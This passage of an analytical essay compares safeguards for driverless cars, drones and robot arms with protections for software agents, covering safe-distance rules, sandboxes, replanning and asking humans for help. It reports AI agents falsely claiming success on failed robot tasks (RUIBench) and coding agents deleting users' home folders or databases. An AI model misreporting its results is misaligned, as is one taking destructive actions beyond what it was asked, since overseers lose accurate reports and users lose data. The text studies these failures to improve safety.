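A safe-distance rule protects a car when the car wrongly predicts what the vehicle ahead will do. A Cruise car hit an articulated bus because it predicted that the bus's hidden front section would keep moving. A rule based only on the distance and speed of the visible rear section could have made the car brake earlier.

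The best-known set of such rules is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, developed at the driving-technology company Mobileye and described in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017). The rules are meant to ensure that a car never causes a crash. They can't keep it out of every crash, because a car boxed in by traffic can't stop others from hitting it.

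For one car following another, the rule assumes a bad case. The front car brakes as hard as it can. The rear car keeps accelerating until it responds, then brakes only moderately. The minimum safe distance is

d = v·t + ½·a·t² + (v + a·t)² / (2b) − w² / (2B),

or zero if the result is negative. Here v is the rear car's speed, w is the front car's speed, t is the response time and a is the rear car's acceleration during that time. The rear car brakes at b or harder, and the front car brakes at B at most.

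In one example, two cars travel at 20 metres per second (45 mph), with a response time of 0.5 seconds and an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared. The rear car brakes at 4 metres per second squared and the front car at 8.

1. While responding, the rear car travels 20 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² = 10.25 metres and reaches 21 metres per second.
2. It then needs 21² / (2 × 4) = 55.1 metres to stop.
3. The front car stops in 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 metres.
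4. The safe distance is 10.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 metres.

Suppose the front car hits a fallen boulder and stops dead. It no longer travels those 25 metres, so the rear car needs a gap of about 65 metres. If it was following 40 metres behind, it hits the front car at about 14 metres per second (32 mph), even though it obeyed the rule.

The rule therefore also has a world model, in which cars never brake harder than B. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this, but they reject removing the limit on B because every car ahead would then have to be treated as if it were standing still, and traffic couldn't flow normally. In this example, with cars 5 metres long, a gap of 40 metres allows about 1,600 cars an hour in each lane, while a gap of 65 metres allows only about 1,000. The researchers want regulators to choose the values, since the choice determines what drivers may assume about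 each other.

Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, list other ways the assumptions can fail. The road may suddenly ice over, a puddle may wet the brakes, or another car may cut in. They also found a gap in the formula, which compares only where the two cars stop. If the rear car has better brakes, it can hit the front car while both are still moving. With the braking figures in the example swapped, the formula gives a safe distance of zero, but the rear car needs about 1.9 metres.

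The argument for the rule is a proof that holds only if these assumptions are true. Koopman and colleagues mention that Intel and Mobileye were using the rule in a test fleet, but they analyse the equations, not crash records. Among foundation-model agents, the filters on robot arms are a close counterpart, because they also enforce a gap. A software agent has no physical distance to keep, so the nearest equivalent may be a rule that it can't delete anything without a working backup, which also prepares for the worst case.

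### Restricting the operating domain

A company can keep a robotaxi within its operating domain, the roads and conditions approved for it, by removing other roads from the map or by not sending out cars when it expects heavy rain.

This safeguard works immediately because engineers don't have to diagnose the fault first. A car that never enters a freeway can't drive into a closed freeway lane, whatever is wrong with its software. That is why Waymo and Zoox both restricted their cars first and changed the software later. Passengers lose some service, and the restriction may add some risk elsewhere because they still have to travel by another route or in another car.

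A restriction works only if someone can tell when its conditions apply. Koopman and colleagues point out that a weather service becomes critical to safety as soon as a car relies on it. In Atlanta, Waymo's car reached a flooded road before any of the alerts it depended on had arrived.

One proposal is to divide a car's operating domain into many small ones, each with its own limits. For example, a car travelling at 25 metres per second on ice, behind another on a good surface, needs a gap of more than half a kilometre. Keeping that distance on a dry summer day would be absurd, so the car would use one set of limits for dry, flat roads and another for icy hills. When approaching a bridge in near-freezing weather, it would assume there was ice before detecting any. If conditions fell outside every small domain, it would normally stop. Engineers could then prove that the car is safe within each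 domain, though it might still choose the wrong one. The proposal leaves much of the method for choosing a domain to later work.

General-purpose agents rarely have an operating domain, because people value them for doing almost anything on request. An agent with command-line access can also do nearly everything its user can do on that computer. A list of permitted folders, commands and databases could serve as an operating domain, but someone has to write it for each job, which is tedious.

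A drone is easier to restrict. In *PEACE* (Uysal, Kehrer and Panichella, 2026), a language model planned drone flights as lists of commands, and a separate layer checked every movement. The layer changed any altitude outside a permitted range to the nearest permitted one, and it cancelled any command that would cross a boundary around the take-off point. The check is simple geometry, so engineers can verify it without understanding the language model. But Uysal and colleagues tested the system only in simulation, and they describe its behaviour on 108 instructions without giving failure rates. The layer also couldn't stop the drone from hitting an obstacle inside the boundary, such as a crane.

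### Confirming critical facts independently

For facts that are dangerous to get wrong, such as whether a drone has landed, a second kind of sensor can catch errors in the first. Waymo combines lidar, which measures shapes, with cameras, which can read signs and traffic lights, and radar, which works better in rain, fog and dust. According to Axios, Waymo found that its cars could detect their surroundings far better with all three than with any of them missing. Waymo gave no figures, and the claim also supports its case against Tesla, which relies on cameras.

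Adding a second sensor system greatly reduces the risk of missing a dangerous object if the two systems' errors are independent. If each system misses such an object once in 30,000 hours, both will miss it together only about once in 900 million hours. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use this kind of argument to cut the testing a car needs from about a billion hours of driving to around 100,000. But if a shared cause, such as heavy smoke, blinds both systems once in a million hours, they will fail together roughly once in a million hours.

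The software also has to combine the sensors in the right way. Suppose a drone has two landing sensors, and each gives a false signal once in 1,000 flights. If the software requires both signals before it stops the motors, it will stop them by mistake about once in a million flights. If either signal is enough, that rises to about once in 500. Requiring both signals makes sense for a landing drone, but not for a car braking for a pedestrian, because waiting for a second sensor could be fatal.

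The counterpart for a software agent is checking the result of an action. For example, after creating a folder, the agent lists the folder's contents before moving anything into it. This check addresses the failure in the Gemini CLI incident, where the agent assumed that a command had worked. The agent must check the actual state of the computer, because consulting its own notes would only confirm its mistake.

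Uysal and colleagues found that an undetected failure in one step of a drone mission could ruin the later steps. They recommend that each command check its own preconditions instead of relying on the language model to check them. That advice seems right for software agents too. A "move files" command that runs only if the destination exists would guard against a missing destination even when the agent doesn't check for one. The closest evidence that checks help agents is the improvement in Anthropic's shop, but that improvement had other possible causes.

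### Fallback actions for cars and software

For a driverless car, stopping and pulling over can each be wrong. A stopped car may be hit from behind or block a fire engine, but Cruise's taxi dragged a pedestrian while trying to pull over, and the Waymo car in Atlanta pulled into a flooded car park. A car therefore needs several fallback actions and a way to choose between them. ASTM requires drone designers to rank their fallback actions, for example by lowest risk, and to supply those actions only with data that has passed the input manager's checks. A fallback action should ideally need less information than the plan it replaces, since bad information may be why the car is using it. For example, Koopman proposes that a car stay still after a collision.

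Stopping can also be wrong for software agents. If an agent is moving customer records between databases and halts halfway, some records may be in both places and others in neither. Many databases solve this with transactions, which group changes so that either all of them take effect or none do.

Agents have other protections that cars lack.

| Protection | How it limits damage | What it can't prevent |
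|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | The agent can touch only a restricted area | Damage inside that area |
| Limited permissions | The agent can read but not delete, for example | Misuse of what it may do |
| Backup | Someone can restore an earlier copy | Loss of work since the last copy |
| Reversible steps | Deleted files go to a recycle bin first | Harm from actions outside the computer |

Restoring an exact earlier state undoes damage more completely than anything a robot can do after a crash. Replit's rollback restored Jason Lemkin's database, but one case doesn't show how often rollbacks succeed. The backup also has to be stored where the agent can't delete it, because an agent with access to both the original and the copy may delete both.

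The evidence that sandboxes prevent damage is suggestive but weak. OpenAI found that Codex deleted home folders mostly when users had given it full access without a sandbox or an automatic review. But if 90% of all sessions ran that way, they would account for about 90% of the deletions even if the protections did nothing. OpenAI would need to compare deletions per 100,000 sessions with and without a sandbox, preferably on the same tasks, since people who switch off the protection may be giving the agent riskier work.

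Sandboxes can also interfere with other safeguards. One may have kept Gemini CLI from checking its new folder. A better sandbox would let an agent read the results of any action it is allowed to take.

None of these protections can unsend an email or undo a delivery that has already arrived. For such actions, a company can make the agent wait for a person's approval, or hold each order for a few minutes so that someone can cancel it. Approval works best for rare and expensive actions, because a person who has to approve hundreds of routine requests a day will probably stop reading them, much as Uber's operator stopped watching the road.

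## Safeguards that help the planner notice its model is wrong

A runtime monitor can stop a bad action, but it doesn't correct the planner's world model. Other safeguards can help the robot or its engineers find errors in the model. The robot can check its predictions against what happens, prepare for more than one outcome, or ask a person. Engineers can also search for omissions from the model before they release the software.

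### Replanning and checking predictions

Closed-loop planning starts each new plan from a fresh observation, so the robot can compare its predictions with what happened. If a robot arm predicts that a cup will rise with its gripper and the cup stays on the table, something in its model is wrong, even if the robot can't tell what.

*EMPIRIC* (2026) describes a planner that attaches an expected result to every step and checks for it afterwards. Suppose the model represents two blocks as glued together, so the expected result is that they rise together. If they separate instead, the robot stops, and the planner can correct its model of the glue. Ordinary replanning might only produce another plan that relies on the same glue.

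Naouali, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *VLCP*, measured how much replanning helps GPT-5.5 control a simulated robot arm by writing short programs for 57 household tasks. In one version, the model wrote a single program for the whole task. In the other, it looked at new camera images about ten times per task and rewrote the program each time. With one attempt per task, the model completed 20 tasks (35.1%) with replanning and 2 (3.5%) without it. In a larger set of recordings with replanning, the robot arm failed to grasp its object in 55 attempts and later lifted it in 15 of them.

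This tenfold gain may be an overestimate. The published instructions tell the model to write code only for the next phase of a task, which suits frequent replanning. If the version that planned only once had the same instructions, its program may often have covered only the first phase. The simulator also supplied exact object positions. Replanning took a median of about 19 seconds, which is acceptable for tidying a kitchen but far too slow for driving.

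In *Using Language Models as Closed-Loop High-Level Planners for Robotics Applications*, Wang, Karnik and colleagues (2025) found a smaller gain with older models. They tested three models on four sorting tasks, with 50 trials of each combination. A planner that could replan when a step failed placed all the objects successfully more often in all 12 combinations, with an average improvement of 21.7%. Seven of the 12 gains were statistically significant.

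The same planner was no better at following the tasks' logical rules, such as which fruit belongs in a salad. Wang and colleagues point out that it had only one chance to replan. Another likely reason is that an impossible movement triggered a new plan but putting the wrong fruit on the plate did not, so feedback couldn't help the planner correct that mistake.

Replanning every two steps brought little further benefit, because each new plan could introduce mistakes as well as correct them. Showing the model its previous plan and which steps had failed helped more. It raised the completion rate in 21 of 24 comparisons, but it also made the model more likely to keep its earlier logical errors.

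### When the same model judges the result

Feedback can fail even when the agent can see the evidence, because the agent has to interpret it. *RUIBench* (2026) tested two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, as robot controllers. When they failed a task, Claude Code still ended by claiming success 82.1% of the time, and Codex did so 70.9% of the time.

The researchers then gave the last images each agent had received to a judge model with no record of the task so far. The judge detected 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's. Codex's judge ran on the same underlying model as Codex, so that model could often detect the failure. The agent's own record of what it had planned and done may have led it to misread the images. A reviewer can therefore be useful even if it runs on the same model as the agent, as long as it doesn't start from the agent's account of events.

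More detailed feedback helped less. When the software reported each failed action to the agent, the agent claimed success on 81.2% of the tasks it failed, down from 87.5%. Automatic retries lowered that share to 75.0% but didn't increase the number of tasks the agent completed. Reports of failed actions can't catch every error, because an arm can carry out every movement correctly and still put the wrong cup in the sink.

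*FailBench* (2026) describes a similar weakness in models that judge whether a robot has succeeded. A model's output often identified a detail as uncertain but still scored the attempt as a success. This finding comes from an informal look at a small share of the errors, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

Agents correct many of their false conclusions. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) examined how people and language models work out the rules of unfamiliar computer games. In 119 successful runs, the models reached 593 wrong conclusions about the rules and corrected 451 of them, or 76%. The rate across all runs is probably lower, because these figures leave out the failed ones. The people reached only 15 wrong conclusions and corrected 11, a similar share.

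### Planning for several possible futures

Checking a prediction afterwards is too late if the error causes a collision. Contingency planning prepares for several outcomes at once. The planner chooses a first action that is acceptable in all of them, and decides on later actions when it knows more.

Suppose a car travelling at 15 metres per second is 40 metres from a driveway, where another car may or may not pull out. Its planner will be able to tell which in one second, and the car can brake at 4 metres per second squared. If it keeps its speed for that second, it has 25 metres left but needs 28 to stop. If it slows at 2 metres per second squared instead, it has 26 metres left and needs only 21. If the other car then stays where it is, slowing down has delayed the first car by only about a tenth of a second. A planner that acts only on the most likely future gives up this protection, as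 Zoox's did in Las Vegas when it predicted too confidently that a car would pull out.

The difficulty is deciding which futures to consider. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (Wang, Schlichting and Kochenderfer, 2025) describes a planner that generates likely failures before it moves. In the simulation, a driverless car crosses a four-way intersection while another car approaches. The driverless car measures the other's position and speed with random errors, and some sequences of errors lead to a collision. These sequences are so rare that the researchers ran about 800 million simulations over three weeks to collect about 5,000 collisions.

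A diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators, was trained to produce error sequences likely to cause a collision given the cars' current positions. It took 25 seconds to generate 1,000 sequences, so a faster network was trained to imitate it and generated the same number in 0.28 seconds. The planner uses the faster network in four steps.

1. It generates 200 sequences of sensor errors.
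2. It simulates what both cars would do in each case and keeps the 40 cases in which they come closest.
3. It finds the path that stays as far as possible from every position the other car reaches in those 40 cases.
4. It carries out the first action, measures again and repeats the process.

Close to the intersection, the network can't generate new failures, so the planner reuses the last set. It discards cases that no longer fit what it observes and takes the most cautious action that any remaining case calls for.

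This planner had 11 collisions in 130,000 simulated runs, while a standard driving formula had 29 in the same number. The planner was also slightly less likely to run out of time. But about 86% of runs with each method ended before the car reached its destination, so the test may have missed collisions that would have happened later.

The planner also has its own world model, which assumes that the other driver always follows the standard formula. The simulated drivers in the test followed it too, so the 200 cases would not include a driver who ignores a stop sign. For oncoming cars, the faster network's coverage of the known collisions was also much lower, at 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.90 for the slower one.

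Researchers are trying similar ideas with foundation-model agents. In *PreFlect* (2026), a language-model agent uses errors from earlier tasks to check its plan for likely failures before acting. In *Verify2Act* (2026), a language model proposes several plans for a robot arm, and a learned world model predicts their results. *Verify2Act* ranked the correct plan first in 96.5% of test cases. Both methods can catch failures that the agent's model can represent, but they don't help much with failures that the model leaves out.

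### Asking a person

An unsure robot can ask for help, but it will make mistakes if it rarely asks, and people will stop using it if it asks too often. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, a method for robots with language-model planners that balances these risks using a statistical technique called conformal prediction. In the paper's example, someone tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, but there is a plastic bowl and a metal one.

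1. Engineers collect n past tasks and mark the right action in each.
2. For each task, the language model gives every possible action a probability. The task's score is 1 minus the probability of the right action, so a high score means that the model did badly.
3. The engineers choose ε, the share of failures they will accept. They sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the ⌈(n+1)(1−ε)⌉/n quantile as the threshold. The brackets mean rounding up.
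4. In a new task, the robot keeps every action for which 1 minus the probability is no higher than the threshold.
5. If one action remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks a person to choose.

With n = 400 and ε = 0.15, 401 × 0.85 = 340.85, which rounds up to 341, so the threshold is the 341st of the 400 ordered scores. Suppose that score is 0.7, so the robot keeps every action with a probability of at least 0.3. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.5 and the metal bowl 0.4, the robot asks. If it gives them 0.9 and 0.05, the robot heats the plastic bowl.

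The method works because the score of a new task of the same kind as the old ones is equally likely to land in any of 401 places in the order. The right action stays on the list if the score lands in one of the first 341, which has a probability of 341/401, or just over 85%. This is an average over all the sets of 400 tasks that the engineers might have collected. To be 99% sure of reaching 85% with the set they have, Ren and colleagues use a stricter threshold, which for 400 tasks is about the 357th score.

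The argument doesn't require the model's probabilities to be accurate. In a kitchen task, a weaker language model still reached the target success rate, but it asked for help 86% of the time, compared with 67% for the stronger model. In a test where a real robot arm sorted toy food, the robot completed 74% of the trials with help, against a target of 75%, and 38% without help, though it asked at least one question in 92% of the trials.

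The guarantee fails when new situations differ from the calibration tasks, as they probably did in most of the accidents. The sand under Ingenuity was unlike the ground JPL had designed for, and few collections of past drives would include a pickup facing backwards behind a tow truck. If a model gives "drive on" a probability of 0.95 at a flooded road, only one action remains and the car doesn't ask for help. Even when the calibration tasks include floods, the guarantee covers only the average success rate across all tasks. If one task in 100 involves a flood, a robot can fail at every flood and still succeed 85% of the time.

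Later work addresses parts of this problem. Introspective planning, a 2024 extension of KnowNo, retrieves explanations of similar past tasks before the robot chooses, which reduces unnecessary questions. But it keeps the calibration step and the assumption behind it. Adaptive conformal inference, a more general 2021 method, adjusts the threshold as mistakes occur. That suits gradual change, such as a new owner with different habits, but it can't prevent the first mistake in a new situation, which in a car may kill someone.

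KnowNo also assumes that the person answers correctly. In Austin, Waymo's remote employee gave the wrong answer to a car's query about a school bus.

### What happens when every car asks at once

Waymo's remote staff usually answer questions and make suggestions, while the car remains responsible for driving. In February 2026, about 70 of them were on duty worldwide at any time for 3,000 cars.

Outsiders can't tell how often the cars need remote operators. In *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the office of US senator Edward J. Markey reports that all seven companies it asked refused to disclose the figure. All seven assured it that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, which the Austin incident puts in doubt. The office also criticises Waymo for using staff abroad, whose connection has a delay of 250 milliseconds, compared with 150 for staff in the US. But the extra tenth of a second matters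 little when a car is stationary, and according to the NTSB the wrong answer in Austin came from someone in Michigan.

A much longer delay occurred on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that they can go, and then wait for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company had introduced these requests as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

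According to the timeline Waymo (2026) gave California's utilities regulator, 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above normal, answers slowed, and some cars stood waiting at intersections. Waymo suspended service at about 5.55 p.m.

Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that counted as needing outside help, though ordinary traffic caused some of them. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, seems to have mistaken the number of stops for the number of cars when it writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled. It also reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. People had to retrieve cars at least 63 times.

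A small increase in how often cars request help can produce a long queue. Suppose 70 staff can each answer two requests a minute, or 140 in total. If 700 cars each send a request every seven minutes, the staff receive 100 requests a minute and keep up. If each car sends one every four minutes, they receive 175, and the backlog starts to grow by 35 requests a minute.

Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. That seems right, because waiting for an answer was a sensible rule for one car, but the plan for the whole fleet didn't allow for hundreds of cars needing help for the same reason. Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford's law school, adds that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff may have needed to free them in a particular order, which is hard if the system treats each car as independent.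 Warehouse software solves a similar problem with action dependency graphs.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals. Its staff can also mark an area as having a power cut, so that cars there send fewer requests. This tells the cars that the power is out, but people then check fewer of their decisions. The alert may not help when something else, such as heavy smoke, makes many cars send requests at once. Companies whose software agents wait for a person's approval could face a similar backlog if an outage interrupts thousands of agents together.

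### Finding omissions before release

In scenario testing, engineers write a list of situations and check how the software responds to each. They usually vary the details, so ten spacings between traffic cones, ten speeds, ten kinds of lighting and ten traffic patterns give 10,000 versions of one closed lane. But none includes a police officer waving cars through unless someone thinks to add one.

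Learned world models can make unusual scenes much easier to produce. In February 2026, Waymo (2026) introduced a simulator built on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive 3D environments. The simulator produces camera images and lidar data. Engineers can change a scene by describing what they want, or replay a recorded drive with a different action to see what would have happened. Waymo argues that because Genie 3 was trained on a very large and varied set of videos, the simulator can show things the company's cars have never encountered, such as a tornado or an elephant.

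One of Waymo's published examples of simulated scenes shows a flooded suburban street with furniture floating in the water. Two months later, one of its cars drove into a flooded road in San Antonio. Generating a flood helps only if someone also runs the scene at the right speed, on the right kind of road, and checks that the car stops. The simulated water also has to behave realistically, because a car that learns from floods without a current may underestimate real ones. Waymo published no figures on how many faults it has found using the simulator.

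A regression test reruns old scenes after every software change to check that the change hasn't broken anything. It is well suited to catching faults introduced by an update, such as the changed prediction that sent Waymo's cars past school buses. If an update makes a car fail in 1% of scenes with a stopped school bus, testing 300 different scenes of this kind has about a 95% chance of revealing the fault. The test must cover the whole drive past the bus, because a car that stops correctly may still set off too early.

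In a staged release, a company installs an update in a few cars first and watches for problems. If a car shows a fault on average once in 1,000 days of driving, a two-week trial with 50 cars has about an even chance of revealing it. The trial also has to include the conditions that cause the fault, so a trial in July, when most schools are closed, would have revealed little about school buses.

Two safety standards require companies to look for omissions more systematically. ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise when nothing in a vehicle is broken but its design is inadequate for the situation. It calls for manufacturers to reduce the risk from known dangerous situations and to search for unknown ones. UL 4600 (first published in 2020) calls for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a product is acceptably safe. To make that argument, Uber would have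 had to defend its assumption that pedestrians have a goal only near a crosswalk, which its own operators knew to be false.

Makers of foundation-model agents use some of these methods. Anthropic used both scenario testing and a staged release for its browser agent, Claude for Chrome. It tested the agent on 123 cases of attempted manipulation before opening it to 1,000 subscribers in August 2025. The tests covered deliberate attacks, not the agent's ordinary mistakes. The shop in Anthropic's office was also a small trial, in which errors cost little money. Google DeepMind has used its video generator, Veo, to test robot policies in generated scenes.

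There is less evidence that agent makers run regression tests for destructive mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol deleted most of a user's home folder the day after its release, so any such test either missed the fault or didn't stop the release. ISO 21448 applies to road vehicles and UL 4600 was written mainly for them, so neither fits a coding agent directly. The idea of a safety case has carried over further. Google DeepMind's safety framework calls for one before the company releases a model that reaches certain dangerous capability levels. But the framework covers severe harms such as large cyberattacks, so an agent that deletes the wrong folder would not trigger it.
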